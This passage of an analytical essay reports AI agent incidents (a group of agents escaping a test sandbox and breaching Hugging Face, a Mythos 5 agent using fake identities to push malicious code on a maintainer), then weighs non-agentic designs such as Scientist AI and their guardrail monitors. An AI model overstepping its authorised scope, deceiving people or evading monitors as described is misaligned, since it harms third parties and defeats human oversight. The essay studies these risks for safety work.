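Second, a group can run experiments that one agent can't. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it never sees how that answer is scored. On the message board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it shut down. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also cautioned that the group never found a general way to deceive the scoring system, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.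 In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them did.

Copies can also keep a project going for much longer than any one agent lasts. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with a larger budget, which then organised much of the work. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

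New ideas mattered at several points. The agents found and exploited previously unreported faults, including one that gave them access to the internet. But OpenAI says that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and using exposed login details is a very old trick. The agents also reinvented some existing methods. Two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes, and agents began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Most of this creativity looks combinational or exploratory in Boden's terms.

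Speed is harder to assess. Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's system, they got administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. But OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, about nine days after it began. On 27 June, an alert had led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. Human attackers can also do a lot of damage in nine days, so some of the apparent advantage of speed came from the slow response.

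### A single agent that kept trying

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
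| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and ended the runs within an hour of noticing the problem.

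The agent's main advantage was persistence. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the central run lasted more than 30 hours. The agent didn't need a large group, although it left public notes offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used some of what it had left. Its use of false references wasn't new, since con artists have always used them, but AISI had never seen a model try it on real people. Speed didn't help much because a person had to approve the code, and this review slowed the agent just as it slows people who use AI tools.

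AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a setup error had led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. But in some runs agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI isn't sure whether the agent knew the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person.

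### Willingness and ability in simulated attacks

Evaluators can use simulations to study this kind of behaviour without putting real people at risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers the model's abilities and safety, describes independent tests that used simulations.

According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which try to reach a target through software the target relies on. It also created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without getting it.

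In the same system card, OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be true, because a model can go beyond its scope less often than its predecessor and still do so sometimes. It could even do more harm, since the share of runs with a completed attack is

(share of runs in which the model tries) × (share of those attempts that succeed).

Take made-up numbers for two hypothetical models. The older model attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6% of runs. The newer model attempts one in 30% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it completes one in 27%. OpenAI's evaluations may also have used different tasks from the independent ones, and Astra may behave better on OpenAI's tasks.

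Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides separate evidence that Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited previously unknown faults that Sol had missed, although it still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. New ideas may therefore make its attacks more likely to succeed. But Astra may also be better at carrying out a known plan, and we can't tell from the success rate alone which helped it more.

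### Whether the capacities add or multiply

If speed, creativity and agency each add a separate danger, removing one leaves the danger from the other two. They may instead multiply, each making the others more dangerous, in which case removing one completely may remove nearly all the danger. The hope that people can safely use fast, creative tools without agency depends on something like multiplication.

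None of the incidents varied one capacity while the others stayed the same, so we can only infer how they would have gone otherwise.

The same model, used as a single-answer tool, would almost certainly not have broken into Hugging Face. At worst it would have returned a wrong answer, a calculated flag or a description of an attack, which a person would have had to carry out. A criminal could do that, so removing the model's agency doesn't prevent misuse. Hugging Face could also have used such a tool to look for the faults in its code. The tool might have missed some, because the agents learned a lot by trying things on the live system.

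A single slow agent might still have done some harm, since one agent found both the exposed login details and the first way to get private data. But it would probably not have got as far. At a tenth of the speed, the 13-hour stage would have taken more than five days, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of the first command. However, a quieter attack might have taken longer to notice.

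Many fast agents limited to known methods would probably have had more trouble leaving the test environment, because the actual agents reached the internet through a previously unknown fault. If the limited agents had got out, they could have used the exposed login details, but they might not have reached Hugging Face's production servers. In AISI's tests, where agents already had internet access, a known method was enough for a serious attempt. So new methods matter more when defenders have blocked the known ones.

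The formula for the value of many guesses also suggests that the capacities often multiply. For *N* agents that each make *r* attempts per hour and give up after *t* hours, the number of guesses is *N* × *r* × *t*. If each has a chance *p* of getting past a defence, the chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *r* × *t*).

For example, if *p* is 1 in 10,000:

| Agents | Attempts per hour each | Hours before giving up | Total attempts | Chance of getting through |
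|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 24 | 2,400 | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24,000 | 91% |

Speed helps a persistent group much more than a single agent. Making one agent ten times faster adds about 2 percentage points to its chance of success, while making a hundred agents ten times faster adds about 70 to theirs. But more speed adds hardly anything if the agents are already almost certain to succeed. If the defence stops every method they can think of, *p* is zero, and no amount of speed or persistence will help.

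In this example, copies, speed and persistence can replace each other, because only the total number of attempts matters. In real attacks, copies of one model often repeat each other's attempts, which makes a large group less useful than the formula implies, but agents that share their discoveries can build on each other's progress, which makes the group more useful. Speed also matters more when somebody is about to notice the attack.

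### An experiment that would separate them

To find out how the capacities combine, researchers would have to use one model and one kind of task, with a simulated network and simulated people, and vary each capacity separately:

| Capacity | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The model works at a tenth of its normal speed while the defenders work at theirs | The model works at normal speed |
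| Copies | One agent | 100 agents that can communicate |
| Autonomy | The model gives one answer at a time, and a person decides whether to act on it | The model acts for itself |
| New ideas needed | The network has only published faults, and the model has a list of them | All the network's faults are new |

This gives 16 combinations. If the capacities multiply each other's effects, making the model faster should increase the number of successful attacks much more when it is an agent than when it is a tool, and more still when there are many copies. Researchers should record attempts and successes separately, so that they can distinguish a model's tendency to attack from its ability to succeed. They would also need runs in which 100 agents share the same total computing power as one, since otherwise any benefit of copies might come from the extra computing.

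The experiment would be expensive but possible. Researchers would need roughly 40 runs for each combination to have a good chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 30% one. The 16 combinations would therefore take about 640 runs, around five times AISI's 122. Rarer attacks would require many more.

Existing studies have partly isolated individual factors. OpenAI's test with its production instructions changed the limits on a model's behaviour without changing the model, but it also changed the surrounding software. OpenAI's comparison of reasoning allowances came close to varying persistence alone, but a larger allowance also gives a model more chances to have a good idea. Outside cybersecurity, Hackenburg and colleagues came close to varying speed alone when they slowed their persuasive AI, but they also shortened its messages.

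The most useful addition would be human teams that attack and defend the network. In some runs, people would attack it using the same model as a tool, and comparing their results with the agent's would show how much the agent gains by acting for itself. In others, people with the tool would defend the network against the agent. If the defenders did well against one agent but lost to 100 communicating agents with the same total computing budget, coordination would be a bigger problem for them than any single agent's speed or ideas. If they lost to one agent at normal speed but beat it when it was slowed, they would gain more from responding faster than from having a more inventive tool.

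## Proposals for building capable AI without agency

People with tools can hold off a misaligned agent only if the tools are good enough and don't become agents themselves. Since buyers often prefer agents, several researchers have looked for ways to build very capable AI that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Eric Drexler proposes that many limited services do the work of a single general agent. Anthony Aguirre would forbid one combination of abilities, and Barak and Edelman suggest extracting an agent's useful parts and using only those.

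### Scientist AI: theories and probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called "Scientist AI", which has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

The world model gives each theory a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is:

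*P*(theory | data) is proportional to *P*(data | theory) × 2^(−*L*),

where *L* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down.

Suppose fish are dying in a lake, either from a factory's waste or because warm water holds less oxygen. If the warm-water theory takes two more bits to write down, it starts with a quarter of the factory theory's weight. If the deaths are six times as likely under the warm-water theory, it ends up ahead by 6 to 4, so the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The chance that fish will still be dying a month after the factory closes is 80% under the warm-water theory and 10% under the factory theory. Weighting these by the theories' probabilities gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%. A system that picked the leading theory would have answered 80%, which is overconfident.

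No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as developers use more computing power. If it does, more computing power would make the system safer, whereas they think it makes agents more dangerous.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" describes three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the range of actions a system can take), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has intelligence but no preferred outcomes, and whose only action is to output a probability. It also starts afresh with every question, so it can't carry a plan over from one question to the next.

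Human writing is a problem for this design because a model that learns to continue what people write may also learn to imitate their motives. The system therefore stores most text as a record of who claimed what. If a claim that a bridge is safe appears on a politician's website, the system treats it as a fact that the claim appeared there, and separately estimates the probability that the bridge is safe. A user who asks about the bridge should get that estimate, not an imitation of the politician.

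### Training that never rewards influence

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If developers rewarded the system when its published forecasts came true, it could learn to choose forecasts that help cause the outcomes they predict.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with "consequence-invariant" training. Developers train the system on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version because of what happened after people used its answers. Later events can enter the next dataset, but only as ordinary observations. The system can still predict how a forecast about the bank would affect the bank. If "it will fail" and "it will survive" would each come true once announced, ordinary,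 human-readable code chooses between them.

The paper also contains a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

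Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. For example, suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps and a predictor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves all 20 is 1 in 10^20. They also argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards the harmful pattern.

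These are reasonable arguments, but nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system, and errors in neural networks are often not independent. A predictor with no hidden goal might still approve all 20 steps because of a single false belief, such as that a certain compound is harmless. The theorem also compares the predictor with the best conclusions one could draw from its data, so it offers no protection against a danger that the data don't reveal.

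One of the system's theories might also contain a hidden agenda. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that the agenda would make the theory longer, which lowers its starting weight. Ten extra bits cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. But better predictions can outweigh this penalty. A theory that makes each of 1,000 observations 1% more likely gains a factor of about 21,000. So the defence depends mainly on their other claim, that an agenda would make predictions worse.

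### LawZero's progress by late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million in initial funding. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, according to LawZero (2026). That September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports, and LawZero plans to use some of the money for its own computing infrastructure.

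Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. The safety paper lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but doesn't include a finished method for it, so nobody outside LawZero can compare a Scientist AI with the agents that companies already sell.

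In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that the Hugging Face attack made him expect serious trouble sooner, and that LawZero has shifted its research to goals that could have an impact earlier. The 2025 plan already included a quick version, in which researchers would adapt an existing language model to estimate risks. This could be useful, but much of the safety argument would no longer apply, because existing models have learned by imitating people and usually from rewards too. The stronger guarantees depend on training a new system from scratch.

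### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had suggested a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational mind that maximises something, and proposes thinking about "Comprehensive AI Services" instead.

Drexler outlines his argument in the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, which he calls "a bunch of tasks to automate". One service might propose a neural network design, another write the code and a third test it. As these services improve, they speed up the development of further services, and eventually people can quickly obtain a service for almost any job. Drexler regards this ability to develop new services as general intelligence, although no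 single system has it. In a passage quoted by Pablo (2022), he describes agents as one class of product among others rather than a "necessary engine of progress".

In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) explains that each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might be given one contract to translate, ten minutes and a fixed amount of computing. It could translate far better than any human and still have no reason to do anything once it finishes.

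Language models don't look much like the narrow services Drexler described, because a single model can translate contracts, write code and plan holidays. Drexler later judged that his general picture had held up quite well, even though the technology had developed in ways he did not anticipate. A company can still turn one model into many services by giving each copy a single task, a budget and a deadline.

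But limits on each copy may not limit the group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a single test task, but they kept the project going by leaving notes for one another. To keep services bounded, developers would also have to control what the services can pass to each other, which is difficult if they are meant to work together.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as AI with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He considers such systems too dangerous to build until people can guarantee that they are secure. AI that lacks at least one of these properties can be what he calls Tool AI, which he argues can provide almost everything humanity wants from AGI.

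His properties match speed, creativity and agency only roughly:

| Aguirre's property | What he means | Closest match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting independently | Agency | A program that follows a fixed rule can act independently with hardly any agency |
| Intelligence | Competence at cognitive tasks | Creativity | It also includes solving familiar problems well |
| Generality | Breadth and adaptability | None | A system can be fast, creative and an agent in one narrow field |

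Speed isn't on his list, so an extremely fast general system could still count as a tool. Generality is a useful addition to the list. AlphaZero is fast and inventive and pursues a goal, but nobody fears that it will take over, because it can only play board games. A self-driving car can cause a crash but can't trick an engineer into giving it a password. Bengio and colleagues also think that narrow agents could be reasonably safe, though they warn that several of them might collude.

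Aguirre's line is hard to draw because a good language model already has two of the three properties, and a simple scaffold can add the third, autonomy. The line therefore has to cover what people connect a model to and how long they let it run, as well as the model itself. All three properties also come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much counts as "high". Models in late 2026 can write software, prove new theorems and work alone for hours, so one could argue that some of them have already crossed the line.

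### Taking the useful parts out of an agent

Barak and Edelman suggest extracting short-term modules from a long-term system. In support, they note that engineers already reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks, a method called transfer learning. They expect the extracted modules to keep most of the original system's usefulness with less of its risk.

In AlphaZero, a network estimates who is winning and lists promising moves, and a search procedure uses both outputs to choose a move. An engineer could remove the search and keep the estimate, which a human player could then use to judge positions.

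Barak and Edelman also point out that AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, which isn't trained with reinforcement learning, and that later versions of Stockfish beat programs that are. Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas but built their own evaluator, so this isn't an example of extraction. It is still encouraging, because it shows that a different method can match an agent's results, which would make extraction unnecessary.

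Even a cleanly extracted module might still reflect the agent's goal. AlphaZero's estimate rates a position by how good it is for winning at chess. If engineers extracted the part of a misaligned business AI that rates company strategies, it would rate them by how well they served the AI's own aim, and the owners might follow its ratings for years before they noticed. A module that predicts next year's sales would be much safer than one that ranks plans. But AlphaZero's designers gave it a separate output for its estimates, and nobody has labelled the parts of a large language model in this way, so such modules would be harder to find there.

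Another problem is that developers have to train the long-term system before anyone can extract anything from it, so the most dangerous system exists first.

### Whether tools like these could do hard research

AI without much agency has already made important contributions to science, and Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as the best-known example. For research that needs new experiments, they propose a cycle in which the AI suggests the experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, and humans carry out those experiments.

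In the lake example, suppose the water has a 90% chance of being low in oxygen if the warm-water theory is true and a 20% chance if the factory theory is true. A low reading would reduce the probability of the factory theory from 40% to 13%, and a normal reading would raise it to 84%. People would learn a lot from either result, but very little from counting the dead fish again. A system can therefore choose what to test next without having a stake in the result, which gives it much of the learning advantage that Gwern attributes to agents.

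Finding the right theory is harder. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. You can measure your own altitude and guess where other mountains might be, but you may miss a whole range. Their system can evaluate every theory that humans have already proposed, which is a good start, but it is not guaranteed to find a better one.

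In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates the probability that each is true. The paper places any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", in separate code that people can inspect. Bengio's design therefore mainly separates prediction from agency, and it leaves open whether the most difficult creative work can be done without agency. If that work requires hundreds of choices about which idea to pursue, the inspectable code will have to make them, perhaps by using the predictor to estimate which idea is most likely to succeed. The whole system would then direct its own thinking, though people could at least read the rules it follows.

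Drexler's services should do well when people can divide a project into clear tasks. But handing work from one service to the next takes time. If a project passes through 20 services that need a minute each, and a person spends half an hour on each of the 19 handovers, the project takes nearly ten hours. Connecting the services directly would reduce the total to 20 minutes, but the result would look a lot like an agent. People also can't always tell beforehand which services a project will need, as in Deutsch's example of uranium.

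Aguirre's tools might come closest to matching agents, because his rule allows them to be as intelligent and general as developers can make them, as long as they aren't very autonomous. How far they fall short depends on how often they have to stop for human input. An extracted module could match its parent on familiar problems, but it contains only what the parent had learned by the time engineers removed it, while the parent can keep learning from new experiments.

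### How easily a user could add the agency back

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it, in a loop, what someone should do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. For example, a system that accurately predicts what an expert thief would do next can be used to plan thefts well.

Their defence is to have another copy of the system check each question and answer, and to withhold anything too likely to cause harm. This should work against a customer who reaches the system through a company's website, but it won't stop somebody who has a copy of the model and leaves the check out. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes "agentic extensions" as a current research direction.

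The same loop would turn Drexler's services into an agent if one of them is good at planning, and it would give Aguirre's general tools the autonomy they lack. A narrow extracted module is the hardest to turn into an agent, because no loop will make a chess evaluator write a phishing email. Broader modules are more useful to their owners, but also to someone who wants to build an agent.

So none of these proposals makes it technically impossible to add agency, but they make it more likely that the agency comes from outside the model, through a goal that a person wrote. That would be better than the model having a goal that nobody chose, provided that the person means well.

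### Who checks the answers

For Scientist AI, the checker is mostly another Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that works in three steps:

1. It lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if that probability is above a limit that people have set.

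This could save people a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A person would then review about 100 blocked actions instead of all 10,000. The harmful one would nearly always be among them, unless the agent had learned which harmful actions the guardrail fails to block.

Someone could mislead the system by describing an impossible situation. The probability of *Y* given *X* is *P*(*X* and *Y*) / *P*(*X*). If *X* is impossible, this is 0/0, so any answer is consistent with the training. The 2025 design therefore rejects questions whose assumptions are contradictory or extremely unlikely.

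Bengio told the Guardian, in remarks reported by TRT World, that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This makes the proposal demanding, since every improvement in agents would require an equally good predictor. People can ask the predictor for its reasons and then for the reasons behind those, but Bengio and colleagues accept that its most precise answers will often be hard to explain fully, just as a physicist can catch a ball without being able to say how.

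A limited service is easier to check because people can test it on thousands of similar jobs. But testing each service separately won't catch harm that comes from combining them. One service might find a software fault for a security team and another might write a clear summary of it, and together they would have produced instructions for an attacker. For extracted modules, Barak and Edelman rely on verifying an answer often being easier than finding it, which is true of a proof but much less true of a ten-year strategy. Aguirre considers Tool AI manageable in principle, but he expects society to need new forms of governance for it.

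### What would stop a competitor from building the agent

In Fortune (2026), Bengio calls the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". If one company or country adopts Scientist AI, its rivals can still sell agents. His 2025 paper concludes that only global coordination can solve this. He and his co-authors hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits of AI safely. If governments don't agree, Scientist AI could at least serve as a guardrail that monitors agents that others build.

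Drexler argues that nobody needs a general agent, because services can do the same productive work. If he is right, a company that builds one takes on extra risk for little extra benefit. His argument is plausible for a hospital or an engineering firm that knows what it wants done, but less so for an owner who only wants more money and doesn't care how the system gets it. That owner has no specific services to request and would value an agent that looks for opportunities by itself.

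Barak and Edelman's argument similarly depends on the extracted modules being about as powerful as the original. If the modules are much weaker, a competitor has a strong reason to keep the whole agent.

Aguirre is the only one of the four whose central proposal is a prohibition. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that turning away from AGI wouldn't mean compromising on national security. This is less convincing because governments can't reliably detect a forbidden system. They have a fair chance of noticing a huge data centre, but much less chance of noticing that somebody has put a permitted model in a loop and left it running for a month.

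### When a person supplies the goal

Removing agency from an AI system doesn't stop people with harmful goals from misusing it. If a doctor can use a predictor to find which mutation makes a virus less dangerous, someone else could use it to find which one makes the virus more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list biological weapons, explosives and propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, and say that technical measures alone can't prevent them.

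The person still has to carry out the plan, and for biological weapons this means skilled laboratory work. Language models now beat experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, but a novice who gets good instructions may still contaminate the sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much the models help with the practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models available in mid-2025, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

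On the main measure, 5.2% of the novices with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI help and five without it. The models of the time didn't make most novices competent at laboratory work. This fits the evidence that writing code much faster led to only a modest rise in software releases.

But a difference of one person is far too small to show that AI made the novices worse, and the trial could also have missed a real benefit. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% without help, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had raised the rate to about 22%. The trial would probably have missed a doubling to about 13%, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

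The trial also doesn't show how much newer models help. A model from late 2026 might identify a novice's mistake that a 2025 model missed, or the novice's lack of manual skill might still be the main obstacle. The result may not apply to people with some laboratory training, since they are less likely to fail at the practical steps and might benefit more from good advice. Researchers would need about 620 novices, roughly four times as many as in this trial, to have the same 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and they would have to finish before the models they were testing went out of date.

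If a tool without goals finds a fault in a hospital's software and writes a program to exploit it, a criminal only has to run the program, because computer crime has no step comparable to laboratory work.
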